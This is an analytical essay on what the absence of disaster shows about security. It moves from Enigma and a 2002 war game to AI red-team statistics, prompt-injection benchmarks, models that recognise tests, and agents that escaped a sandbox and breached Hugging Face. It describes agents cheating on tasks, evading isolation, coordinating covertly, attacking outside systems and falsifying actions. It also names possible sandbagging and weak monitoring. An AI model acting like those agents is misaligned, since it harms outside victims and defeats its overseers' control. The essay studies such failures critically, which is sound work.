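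A navy could not tell from the lack of an obvious disaster whether its cipher was secure or the Allies were secretly reading it, because the Allies worked to make the two cases look alike. Before attacking a supply ship or U-boat that they had located from its messages, they usually sent an aircraft to "discover" it. Suppose an aircraft sighting precedes 80% of sinkings when the cipher is secure, but only 20% when the enemy reads it and takes no precautions. A sighting before a sinking is then evidence that the cipher is secure, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the enemy arranges sightings and raises the 20% to 78%, the ratio falls to 1.03, and even ten such sightings would multiply the odds of security by only 1.3.

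The German navy could have learned more by sending a few false meeting places in Enigma and watching whether the Allies turned up. Their absence would have proved little, since they might have suspected a trap or stayed away to hide that they were reading Enigma. But if they came repeatedly to empty stretches of ocean, radar could not have explained it. To rule out stolen keys as well, the navy would have needed to repeat the test with new keys that very few people had seen.

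In 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within months he showed that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could work out the key. The navy ordered new wheels, but it was too late. The army, navy and intelligence services had also kept evidence from one another. The navy apparently never learned of the Polish messages, and the armed forces' central cipher office did not know about the agent's report from Washington.

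Historians disagree about how confident the Germans were in their ciphers. Ratcliff writes that numerous investigations "all certified their ciphers' security", and Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) says German code makers accepted the truth only when Britain announced it in 1974. Meyer thinks their postwar denials exaggerate their wartime confidence. From 1943 the Germans restricted what they sent by radio, divided traffic among many keys and studied how machines might help an enemy break Enigma. Still, they put off producing an improved wheel that was ready in February 1943, because they considered Enigma secure. They also never lost confidence in a second cipher machine, used for teleprinter messages, though the Allies were reading those messages too.

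The Allies made a similar mistake about the secret that they were reading Enigma messages. The secret had leaked several times and survived partly because German interrogators failed to follow up the leaks. Meyer therefore calls it a non sequitur to conclude from Germany's failure to replace Enigma that Allied secrecy rules had worked.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A war game should avoid some of these problems, because the organisers can see both sides and ask the enemy commander what he was trying to do. In summer 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million game set in 2007. It combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres to test "rapid decisive operations", a theory that better information and coordination would let US forces win quickly. About 350 people played Blue, the US side, and 90 played Red, a hostile power in the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired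 Marine general, led Red.

Van Riper expected Blue to attack, so he struck first with missiles, low-flying aircraft and speedboats full of explosives. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, told the controllers to refloat them.

He had practical reasons. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a landing that had to take place within a 36-hour window. In a briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that some equipment was available only briefly because of operations after the September 11 attacks. He also distinguished an experiment, which tests new ideas, from an exercise, which tests how well forces carry out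 existing ones. If the game had ended when the fleet was sunk, nobody could have tested the ideas for later stages.

This justifies restarting the exercise, but not treating the rest of it as a fair contest. Red could not fire on troop transports and had to place its air defences where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) lists many such restrictions and the reasons he was given. He was told that Red could not start major attacks at night because there were too few staff, and could not use its chemical weapons because Blue's response would have been too highly classified for the game. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers ordered Red to script a surrender on two of them. Van Riper gave up command after six days.

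Zenko thinks popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper, who distrusted the new ideas before the game began and set out to discredit them. But according to the command's own report, "the end state was scripted" to ensure a Blue victory. Blue would have won whether the ideas were good or bad, so its victory is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Officials told the press that the game had validated every major idea, which it could not have done. Kernan was more careful in a later briefing, where he put forward only two of the four main ideas and said the others needed more work.

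Parts of the game were still informative. While aboard an aircraft, the Blue commander stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, apart from a gap of about 15 minutes. Regardless of who won, this was evidence that the communications system worked, at least in favourable conditions. Red put its commander's location into the simulation on 1 August, but Blue could not find him, and from 5 August the controllers scripted his location. Blue's failure to find him was evidence against its intelligence methods, which the final result did not show.

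Red's early victory was not a realistic measure of the danger either. A flaw in the simulation prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer excluded every hit by those missiles, he found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. One trial could not show how often such an attack would work, but it was a good reason to study the fleet's defences against that kind of attack.

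### When the enemy learns too

Before the strike, Red rehearsed it over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft. Blue did not react, and Van Riper lists this among the observations that led him to attack. Blue's analysts had already noticed Red aircraft training for what looked like a coordinated strike on an important US ship. Blue may have seen the rehearsal as another day without an attack, but Red learned from it that it could assemble its aircraft without provoking a response.

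An enemy can also hold back to protect a source. If its codebreakers have learned a convoy's route, it may let the convoy pass unless it can arrange a sighting that would plausibly explain an attack. The convoy's owners would then count the safe arrival as evidence that their cipher is secure, when the enemy spared the convoy only so that they would keep using the cipher.

Surviving an attack can even increase the risk from the next one. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success, and an enemy who fails has a 30% chance of discovering a weakness that raises the next attack's chance to 50%. The risk at the next attack is then

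0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%

If the defender has a 60% chance of fixing the weakness in time, the risk falls to about 15%, still higher than before the first attack. This works against the usual reason for reassurance, that weak systems tend to fail early. The engineering firm's intruders may have learned the layout of its network over the weekend, so replacing the stolen password would not return the firm to its position on Wednesday.

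## What AI developers conclude from red-team tests

AI developers can examine their own defences far more easily than the German navy could examine Enigma. They can attack the same model thousands of times, change one thing, attack again and record every attempt. They report the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on prompt injections, jailbreaks (a user's attempts to get around the model's rules) and jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation.

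### Comparisons with earlier models

Developers often judge a new model's risk by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model poses "very low alignment risk", meaning risk from the model itself acting against its developers' intentions. It adds that the risk is higher than for earlier Sonnet models, and that Sonnet 5 is less capable than the company's larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic made similar comparisons in November 2026. The company said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's, and that the model did as well as recent versions, or better, on most alignment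 measures, which leaves open whether it did worse on the others.

If people have used a more capable model without disaster, a less capable one is probably safe too, at least where the danger comes from capability. The inference is weaker if the models have different users. For example, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to selected organisations, while Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards and is widely available. A year without disaster among those organisations would be weak evidence about what the public would do with the same capabilities.

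Anthropic made a safer inference when it launched two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it was the same underlying model. This is reasonable, since the two versions differ mainly in their safeguards. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reassuring, because different models can score alike on a test and behave differently outside it.

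A series of such comparisons can also miss a gradual change. Suppose each new model does harm 20% more often than the one before, and the tests are too small to detect an increase that small. A developer could truthfully report "no significant change" five times in a row while the rate of harm rose to about two and a half times the original.

Kaur calculates that if one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts for each model would detect the difference only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each. A developer who runs the smaller test and finds no difference therefore cannot rule out that one model gives harmful answers twice as often as the other.

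Readers often cannot do this calculation themselves, because developers leave out the numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. She found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none reported with the correlation between related trials. She calls the review preliminary. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't show whether disclosures from 2026 are better.

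Developers may also claim less than their results support. If a risky model would do harm in 1% of cases, 520 clean answers justify shifting the odds tenfold towards safety. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in current system cards.

A test with enough prompts may still use the wrong ones. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the requests. This shows only that the test sets differ from ordinary use. Their designers may well have wanted that, because a test of attacks should resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether these test prompts resemble them.

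### Twelve defences and their original test results

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how much a low attack success rate shows about a defence's robustness. The researchers, some of whom were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they tailored to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

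As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded when the team ran them against two of the defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The team also held an online competition in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

These results put a rough limit on how much evidence the original tests could provide. None of the 12 defences was robust to strong adaptive attacks, yet more than half had passed their designers' tests with attack success rates near zero. If a fragile defence passes such a test more than half the time, a pass multiplies the odds of robustness by less than 2, so it cannot raise a 50% probability above 67%. The tests may be somewhat better than this, because researchers seldom publish a defence that fails their own test. The sample therefore leaves out weak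 defences that failed, much as Wald's sample left out the aircraft that did not return.

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. This is the right standard for someone who expects a skilled and well-funded enemy. A company that worries mainly about casual fraud might reasonably pay for a defence that an expert can break in a week, but it can't learn from a 90% attack success rate whether the expert needs a week or an hour. Defences that consist only of extra instructions to the model may delay the expert only briefly. The team saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

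Some developers of commercial models have also relied on weak tests. Nasr and colleagues cite evaluations by xAI and by the team behind Meta's Llama models among those that reused fixed collections of known attacks. A model can resist every attack in such a collection because its developers trained it on those attacks or similar ones, and still be easy to defeat with a new attack.

### Is prompt injection "largely solved"?

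In 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote on social media that "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". The blogger Alderson, who quotes the post, notes that Cherny attached a chart of results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the figures. Against Claude Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

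The second figure gives a rough idea of how long a persistent attacker would need. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, then

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.98, so *p* ≈ 0.135%

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* ≈ 515

The attacker would have even odds of success after about 515 attempts. Alderson gives an average of about 500, apparently by dividing 1 by the single-attempt figure of 0.002.

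The two published figures don't quite match under this assumption, because a constant 0.2% chance per attempt would give 3.0% within 15 attempts, not 2.0%. Rounding could explain part of the gap, but the gap is much larger for an earlier model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results for up to 100 attempts.

| Attempts against Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Prediction if attempts are independent and alike | Prediction if 37% of scenarios are immune |
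|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column assumes that no attack works in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance of succeeding. These assumptions fit the three numbers well, but other patterns could too. For instance, if the difficulty of the scenarios varied more smoothly, the success rate would keep rising slowly after 100 attempts.

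The figures for Opus 5 fit a similar pattern. Suppose one scenario in 30 is vulnerable, with a 6% chance of success at each attempt, and the other 29 are immune. An attacker facing a random scenario would succeed 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, which matches Gray Swan's measurements. With unlimited attempts, this attacker would succeed only 3.3% of the time. But an attacker who knew which scenario was vulnerable would have an even chance of succeeding within about 11 attempts. The 515 is therefore a useful way to picture a 2% failure rate, but it isn't a forecast for any particular attacker.

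Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts differ. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries against another model. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

The number of potential victims matters as well. Someone who plants malicious text on a popular website makes one attempt against every AI agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the text and each has an independent 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 200 will obey. A rate this low protects a single user quite well, but it doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care which agents obey.

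Alderson mainly objects to the standard Cherny applied. He argues that in computer security, a fix for a known flaw has to work every time, and that 99.99% of the time would not be enough. He would accept "largely solved" if attacks never succeeded in some predictable set of circumstances, or if there were a clear path to a success rate of zero. He compares the 500 attempts with an attack on the AES cipher that needed hundreds of millions of measurements. Manufacturers still thought that attack serious enough to design new hardware against it.

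This standard may be unreachable for a model that has to read text written by strangers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Anthropic had earlier been more cautious than Cherny. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in one of the company's own tests, and describes this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Anthropic also wrote, in a post on its defences, that prompt injection "remains an active area of research".

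Cherny also had other evidence. Willison (2026) quotes a July post in which he called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" across evaluations and red-teaming. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes more of that post, in which Cherny added that attack success "drops to ~0" when Anthropic combines the model with two further layers of defence. If the Gray Swan chart shows results for the model without those layers, 2% overstates the risk to people who use the model with them.

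In another result from Anthropic's system card, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. The exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. A system that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have a 27% chance of passing all 129. The result is good evidence that browser attacks rarely work against Opus 5, but The Decoder's headline implies much more than 129 scenarios can show.

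In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, had found an attack on auto mode, one of the extra layers of protection in Anthropic's coding tool. Rehberger claimed that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. Three days later, Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. Cherny's claim about prompt injection could therefore still be true, even though the attack ran harmful code on the user's computer. Willison agrees with Rehberger that if an agent might attract an attacker, people should run it only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

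### Comparing success rates between models

Schneier's figures also cover other models, with the same number of attempts for each.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
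| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Opus 5 is probably more robust than Opus 4.8, though still far from invulnerable. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about a third as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The first is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. They imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would not show that the new treatment is better. The same mistake can occur when attack success rates are based on different numbers of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0% is ten times Opus 5's rate for the same number of attempts, but 100 times Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%.

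Their second condition is that each rate should accurately measure what it is supposed to measure. Developers often use another AI model or a simple search for certain words to decide whether each attack succeeded. If that method misses more successes against one model than against another, the comparison is biased even when both face identical attacks. The sample of attacks matters too, because a model will look safer relative to rival models on a benchmark if its developer has trained it against the attacks in that benchmark.

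GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6, reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5. Those models serve as a positive control, showing that the attacker works. OpenAI's researchers call GPT-5.6 their most robust model against prompt injections so far, but on the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5.

One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks in GPT-Red's style more than prompt injections in general. The researchers tried to prevent this by training GPT-Red against a varied group of models and by testing GPT-5.6 on attacks unlike those in its training. They report high robustness across many evaluations, so the Gray Swan result may also reflect something particular to that benchmark. They also write that robustness "remains far from solved".

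GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker outside its training too. OpenAI's researchers tested it on scenarios from Gray Swan's public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and it found working attacks in more of them than the human participants had. A model that withstood GPT-Red without having trained against it would therefore have passed a demanding test.

### Models that recognise a test

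These success rates describe how models behave in tests, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that this awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show.

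Astra's 41.1% rate of recognising tests could distort the results slightly or severely. If Astra recognised tests at random and always behaved well when it did, the tests would miss 41.1% of its misbehaviour, and the true rate would be 1.7 times the measured one. But the tests with the most serious temptations may also be the most contrived, and so the easiest to recognise. If Astra recognised 95% of those and behaved well in them, its true rate of serious misbehaviour would be 20 times the measured one. The 41.1% also excludes any recognition that Astra did not reveal.

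Testers can reduce the risk that a model suspects a test by using ordinary work as the test. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably had less reason to suspect that these tasks were a test.

However, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that monitors detect misbehaviour less reliably from its reasoning and actions. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would be flagged half as often even if the two models behaved identically. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, so weaker monitoring is a less plausible explanation for a drop in flags for misbehaviour visible in its actions.

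OpenAI's comparison made Astra look safer than Sol, but tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested the opposite. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack on the supply chain of software used by others, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds. Sol did so in 6.3%. Both results can be correct, because completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more capable model.

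A model that recognises a test makes the results less unreliable when its job is to attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems or reach the internet. Because these models are assigned to attack, they don't need to guess what the test is for. They might still underperform on purpose, which would make the containment look stronger than it is. OpenAI could check for this by leaving a known gap in a copy of the system and recording how often the models find and report it. A low rate would be a reason to distrust the models' failure to find gaps in the real system, whether they were hiding their ability or lacked it.

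### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes hold back a release because of test results. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do in internal tests. In November, OpenAI mentioned the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

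A bad result is usually more informative than a good one when the model may recognise the test. If recognition makes a model behave better, a model that fails is probably at least as bad as it looks. But recognition can also make a model behave worse. It might ignore a limit because it thinks it is in a simulation and expects no real harm, and its failure would then exaggerate the danger. OpenAI could look for this in the model's written reasoning, but the explanation would have to be a good one to justify a release, because such a model could mistake a real setting for a simulation and break rules there too.

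The decision is also some evidence about the models that OpenAI did release, because it shows that the company's tests can return a bad result and that the company will sometimes act on one even when doing so hurts its own interests. Models that passed the same tests therefore deserve more trust than they would if no model had ever failed. How much more depends on how many unsafe models would have passed, which we can't tell from one refusal to release a model.

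If OpenAI retrains GPT-6.1 Astra and it later passes its red-team tests, how much the pass shows will depend on how the company achieved it. Suppose each round of retraining leaves the model unsafe, but an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing the tests each time. By the fourth round, the model will have a 76% chance of having passed at least once. Training against the tests would make a false pass even more likely. OpenAI could learn much more from a new set of tests that is used only once and written by people who had no part in the retraining.

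## What AI developers conclude from incidents with limited damage

AI developers have to interpret unplanned incidents as well as red-team tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was limited. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

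OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions since May, so staff had several chances to decide what this behaviour meant before the break-in.

### What staff knew and decided

Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, and many had no internet access, though they could download software from an internal server. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on this server and found a way to reach the internet through it. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

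| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no decision | None |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and the server to move around the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | None |
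| 5 to 7 July | After the server crashed, responders found that it had an intruder with administrator control | They rebuilt the server, closed the known holes and restarted the tests | The leaders responsible did not know about the message board or what it meant |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | It had not yet linked its agents to the break-in |
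| 19 to 20 July | An alert led responders to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | They found stolen credentials that matched the break-in |

The May sighting was more than a near miss, because the barrier between the agents and the internet had failed. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and others succeeded on 26 May. That same day, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, and does not say whether the team that saw the internet access knew about the repository.

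OpenAI also does not explain why the sighting led to no wider response. The team may have been complacent, assumed that somebody else was dealing with the problem, or taken it for the ordinary cheating that developers often see in training.

By the time of the decision on 27 June, the responders had found that agents who were meant to be isolated were communicating and using the server as a way into the rest of the network. This was much stronger evidence that the isolation had failed than the alert about agents scanning the network. A possible defence of the decision is that the alert was not surprising, because the test measured hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off. If a harmless hacking test sets off such an alert almost as often as a dangerous one, the alert is weak evidence of danger, but this defence does not account for the responders' other findings.

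By 7 July, the staff had repaired the faults they knew about. This made the server safer, but the agents had already found one weakness that gave them internet access and another that gave them administrator control. When nearly every weakness found is new, that suggests more remain, as Böhme argues for software bugs. OpenAI's timeline shows that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Three failures rule out only a success rate above 63%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 35 hours after those attempts.

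The leaders who dealt with the crash lacked the most important information. Developers can rebuild a compromised server, but agents that have learned to share their discoveries will probably look for another way to do so. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new message board had trained while the old one existed. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Each unnoticed escape could therefore make the next one more likely.

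OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how far staff were at fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post for a wider audience, says they "should have".

### What kept the damage down

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

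The attack faded mainly because a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and his co-authors think an unexpected external process probably killed them, since they saw no sign that so many agents were about to run out of budget together. Activity had dropped a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

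Hugging Face's lockout was a deliberate defence, and it worked on the remaining agents. The mass shutdown seems to have been luck. If we divide the credit for limiting the damage between barriers and luck, as with the storm at Duane Arnold, the shutdown deserves a large share, but nobody should count on it happening again.

The agents' goal also limited the damage. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained those answers. One coordinating agent appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face after others found no connection between the company's systems and the test. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or steal from customers would have had no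 reason to stop there.

Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main attack took part in the attack. The refusals show that training had left some agents with limits on what they would do, but too few agents had such limits to protect Hugging Face.

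We do not know whether the agents would have done something worse if doing so had helped them. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out both that question and the question of how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The limited damage is therefore poor evidence that these models would stop short of serious harm.

The investigation had unusual weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

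### Warning shot or governance failure

*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards.

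Recorded Future puts more of the blame on the people running the tests. Its analysts accept that OpenAI may have needed to remove some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but argue that the company should therefore have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation and automatic shutdown when an agent crossed a boundary. They point out that the attack used mostly familiar methods and that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. The attack was new in that agents combined the methods by themselves, over several days and without tiring.

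These readings can both be true, since capable agents and weak supervision would each have made the break-in more likely. The break-in alone doesn't show which mattered more. The earlier warnings support Recorded Future's reading, because the tests went on after staff had seen the agents cross their limits. But the agents also exploited several previously unknown flaws, so a company that only kept its software up to date would still have been exposed.

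It is harder to defend OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare among customers, but it was not rare in OpenAI's own tests. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and with tens of thousands of agents running, thousands probably faced one of them. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. Agents had set up a message board in May, and after the rebuild wiped it, they had a new one within days.

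Some critics distrusted OpenAI's motives as well as its conclusions. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls the first disclosure in July "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that wants to advertise a powerful model has a reason to dramatize the model's escape. But the August report also admits that staff let a test continue after an alert. This admission reflects badly on OpenAI, so it is some evidence that the company was trying to give a full account.

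Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt given to the agents. The prompt would help show how clearly the agents knew their limits. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one particular vulnerability.

One of the investigators was more alarmed, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we get. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because an incident can show that agents are able to coordinate an attack but not how many smaller incidents will come before a much larger one.

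Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and asks why people paid attention to it. This may be partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Airlines similarly improved after accidents and obvious near misses, but not after subtler near misses. OpenAI emphasised safeguards that would have worked, while its critics emphasised the ones that had failed. In Plous's experiments, each side likewise noticed the part of a breakdown that supported its view.

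### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- In a test designed after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the company's usual product instructions and software.
- An automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case that OpenAI tried.
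- The system that now monitors models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The first two results are preliminary, but they are relevant to customers, whose agents run with these safeguards. They are less relevant to the next hacking test, where OpenAI may again need to remove some of the safeguards.

When many agents are running, some may also still attack even if each is 100 times less likely to do so. With that reduction, about seven of the 700 attackers would still have attacked, and it took only one agent to find and post the credentials that gave the others a way in. However, most agents joined after reading the message board, so the attack might never have spread if fewer agents had been active. The real reduction in risk could therefore be smaller or larger than a hundredfold.

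The claim about monitoring relies partly on hindsight. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, we would expect it to catch this incident, and we learn little from that about how it would handle a different one. We would also need to know how often it raises false alarms, because staff who see many of them learn to ignore alarms.

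An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff noticed a problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and stopped the tests only on the third occasion, for about two days. Suppose the new monitor would have had a 95% chance of raising an alert in time. If responders stopped a test one time in three, the chance of preventing the break-in would have been

0.95 × 1/3 ≈ 32%

If a stricter rule had made them stop nine times in ten, it would have been about 86%. OpenAI could check the second number by staging an escape and seeing how its responders react.

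### Two shorter cases

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Limits that were not in place cannot have kept the damage small, so something else must have, such as the organisations' own defences, what the models were trying to do, or chance. The breaches are weak evidence about how well Anthropic's isolation holds when it is set up properly, but stronger evidence that the company could not rely on its tests being set up properly, which is probably easier to fix than weak isolation.

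In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. Open-source projects have people review contributions partly to catch such code, so the review worked as intended. But one rejection is weak evidence that the next reviewer will also refuse. The review is also run by the project rather than the AI's developer, who cannot assume that every project has a careful reviewer with time to look.

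### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack. Staff had reported on 23 July that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The accuracy of such a report depends on how well the company knows which models it is running.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company began to require monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken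 or impossible, which deals with one cause of the behaviour as well as its consequences.

An incident on 20 September tested some of these changes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. The complaint alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

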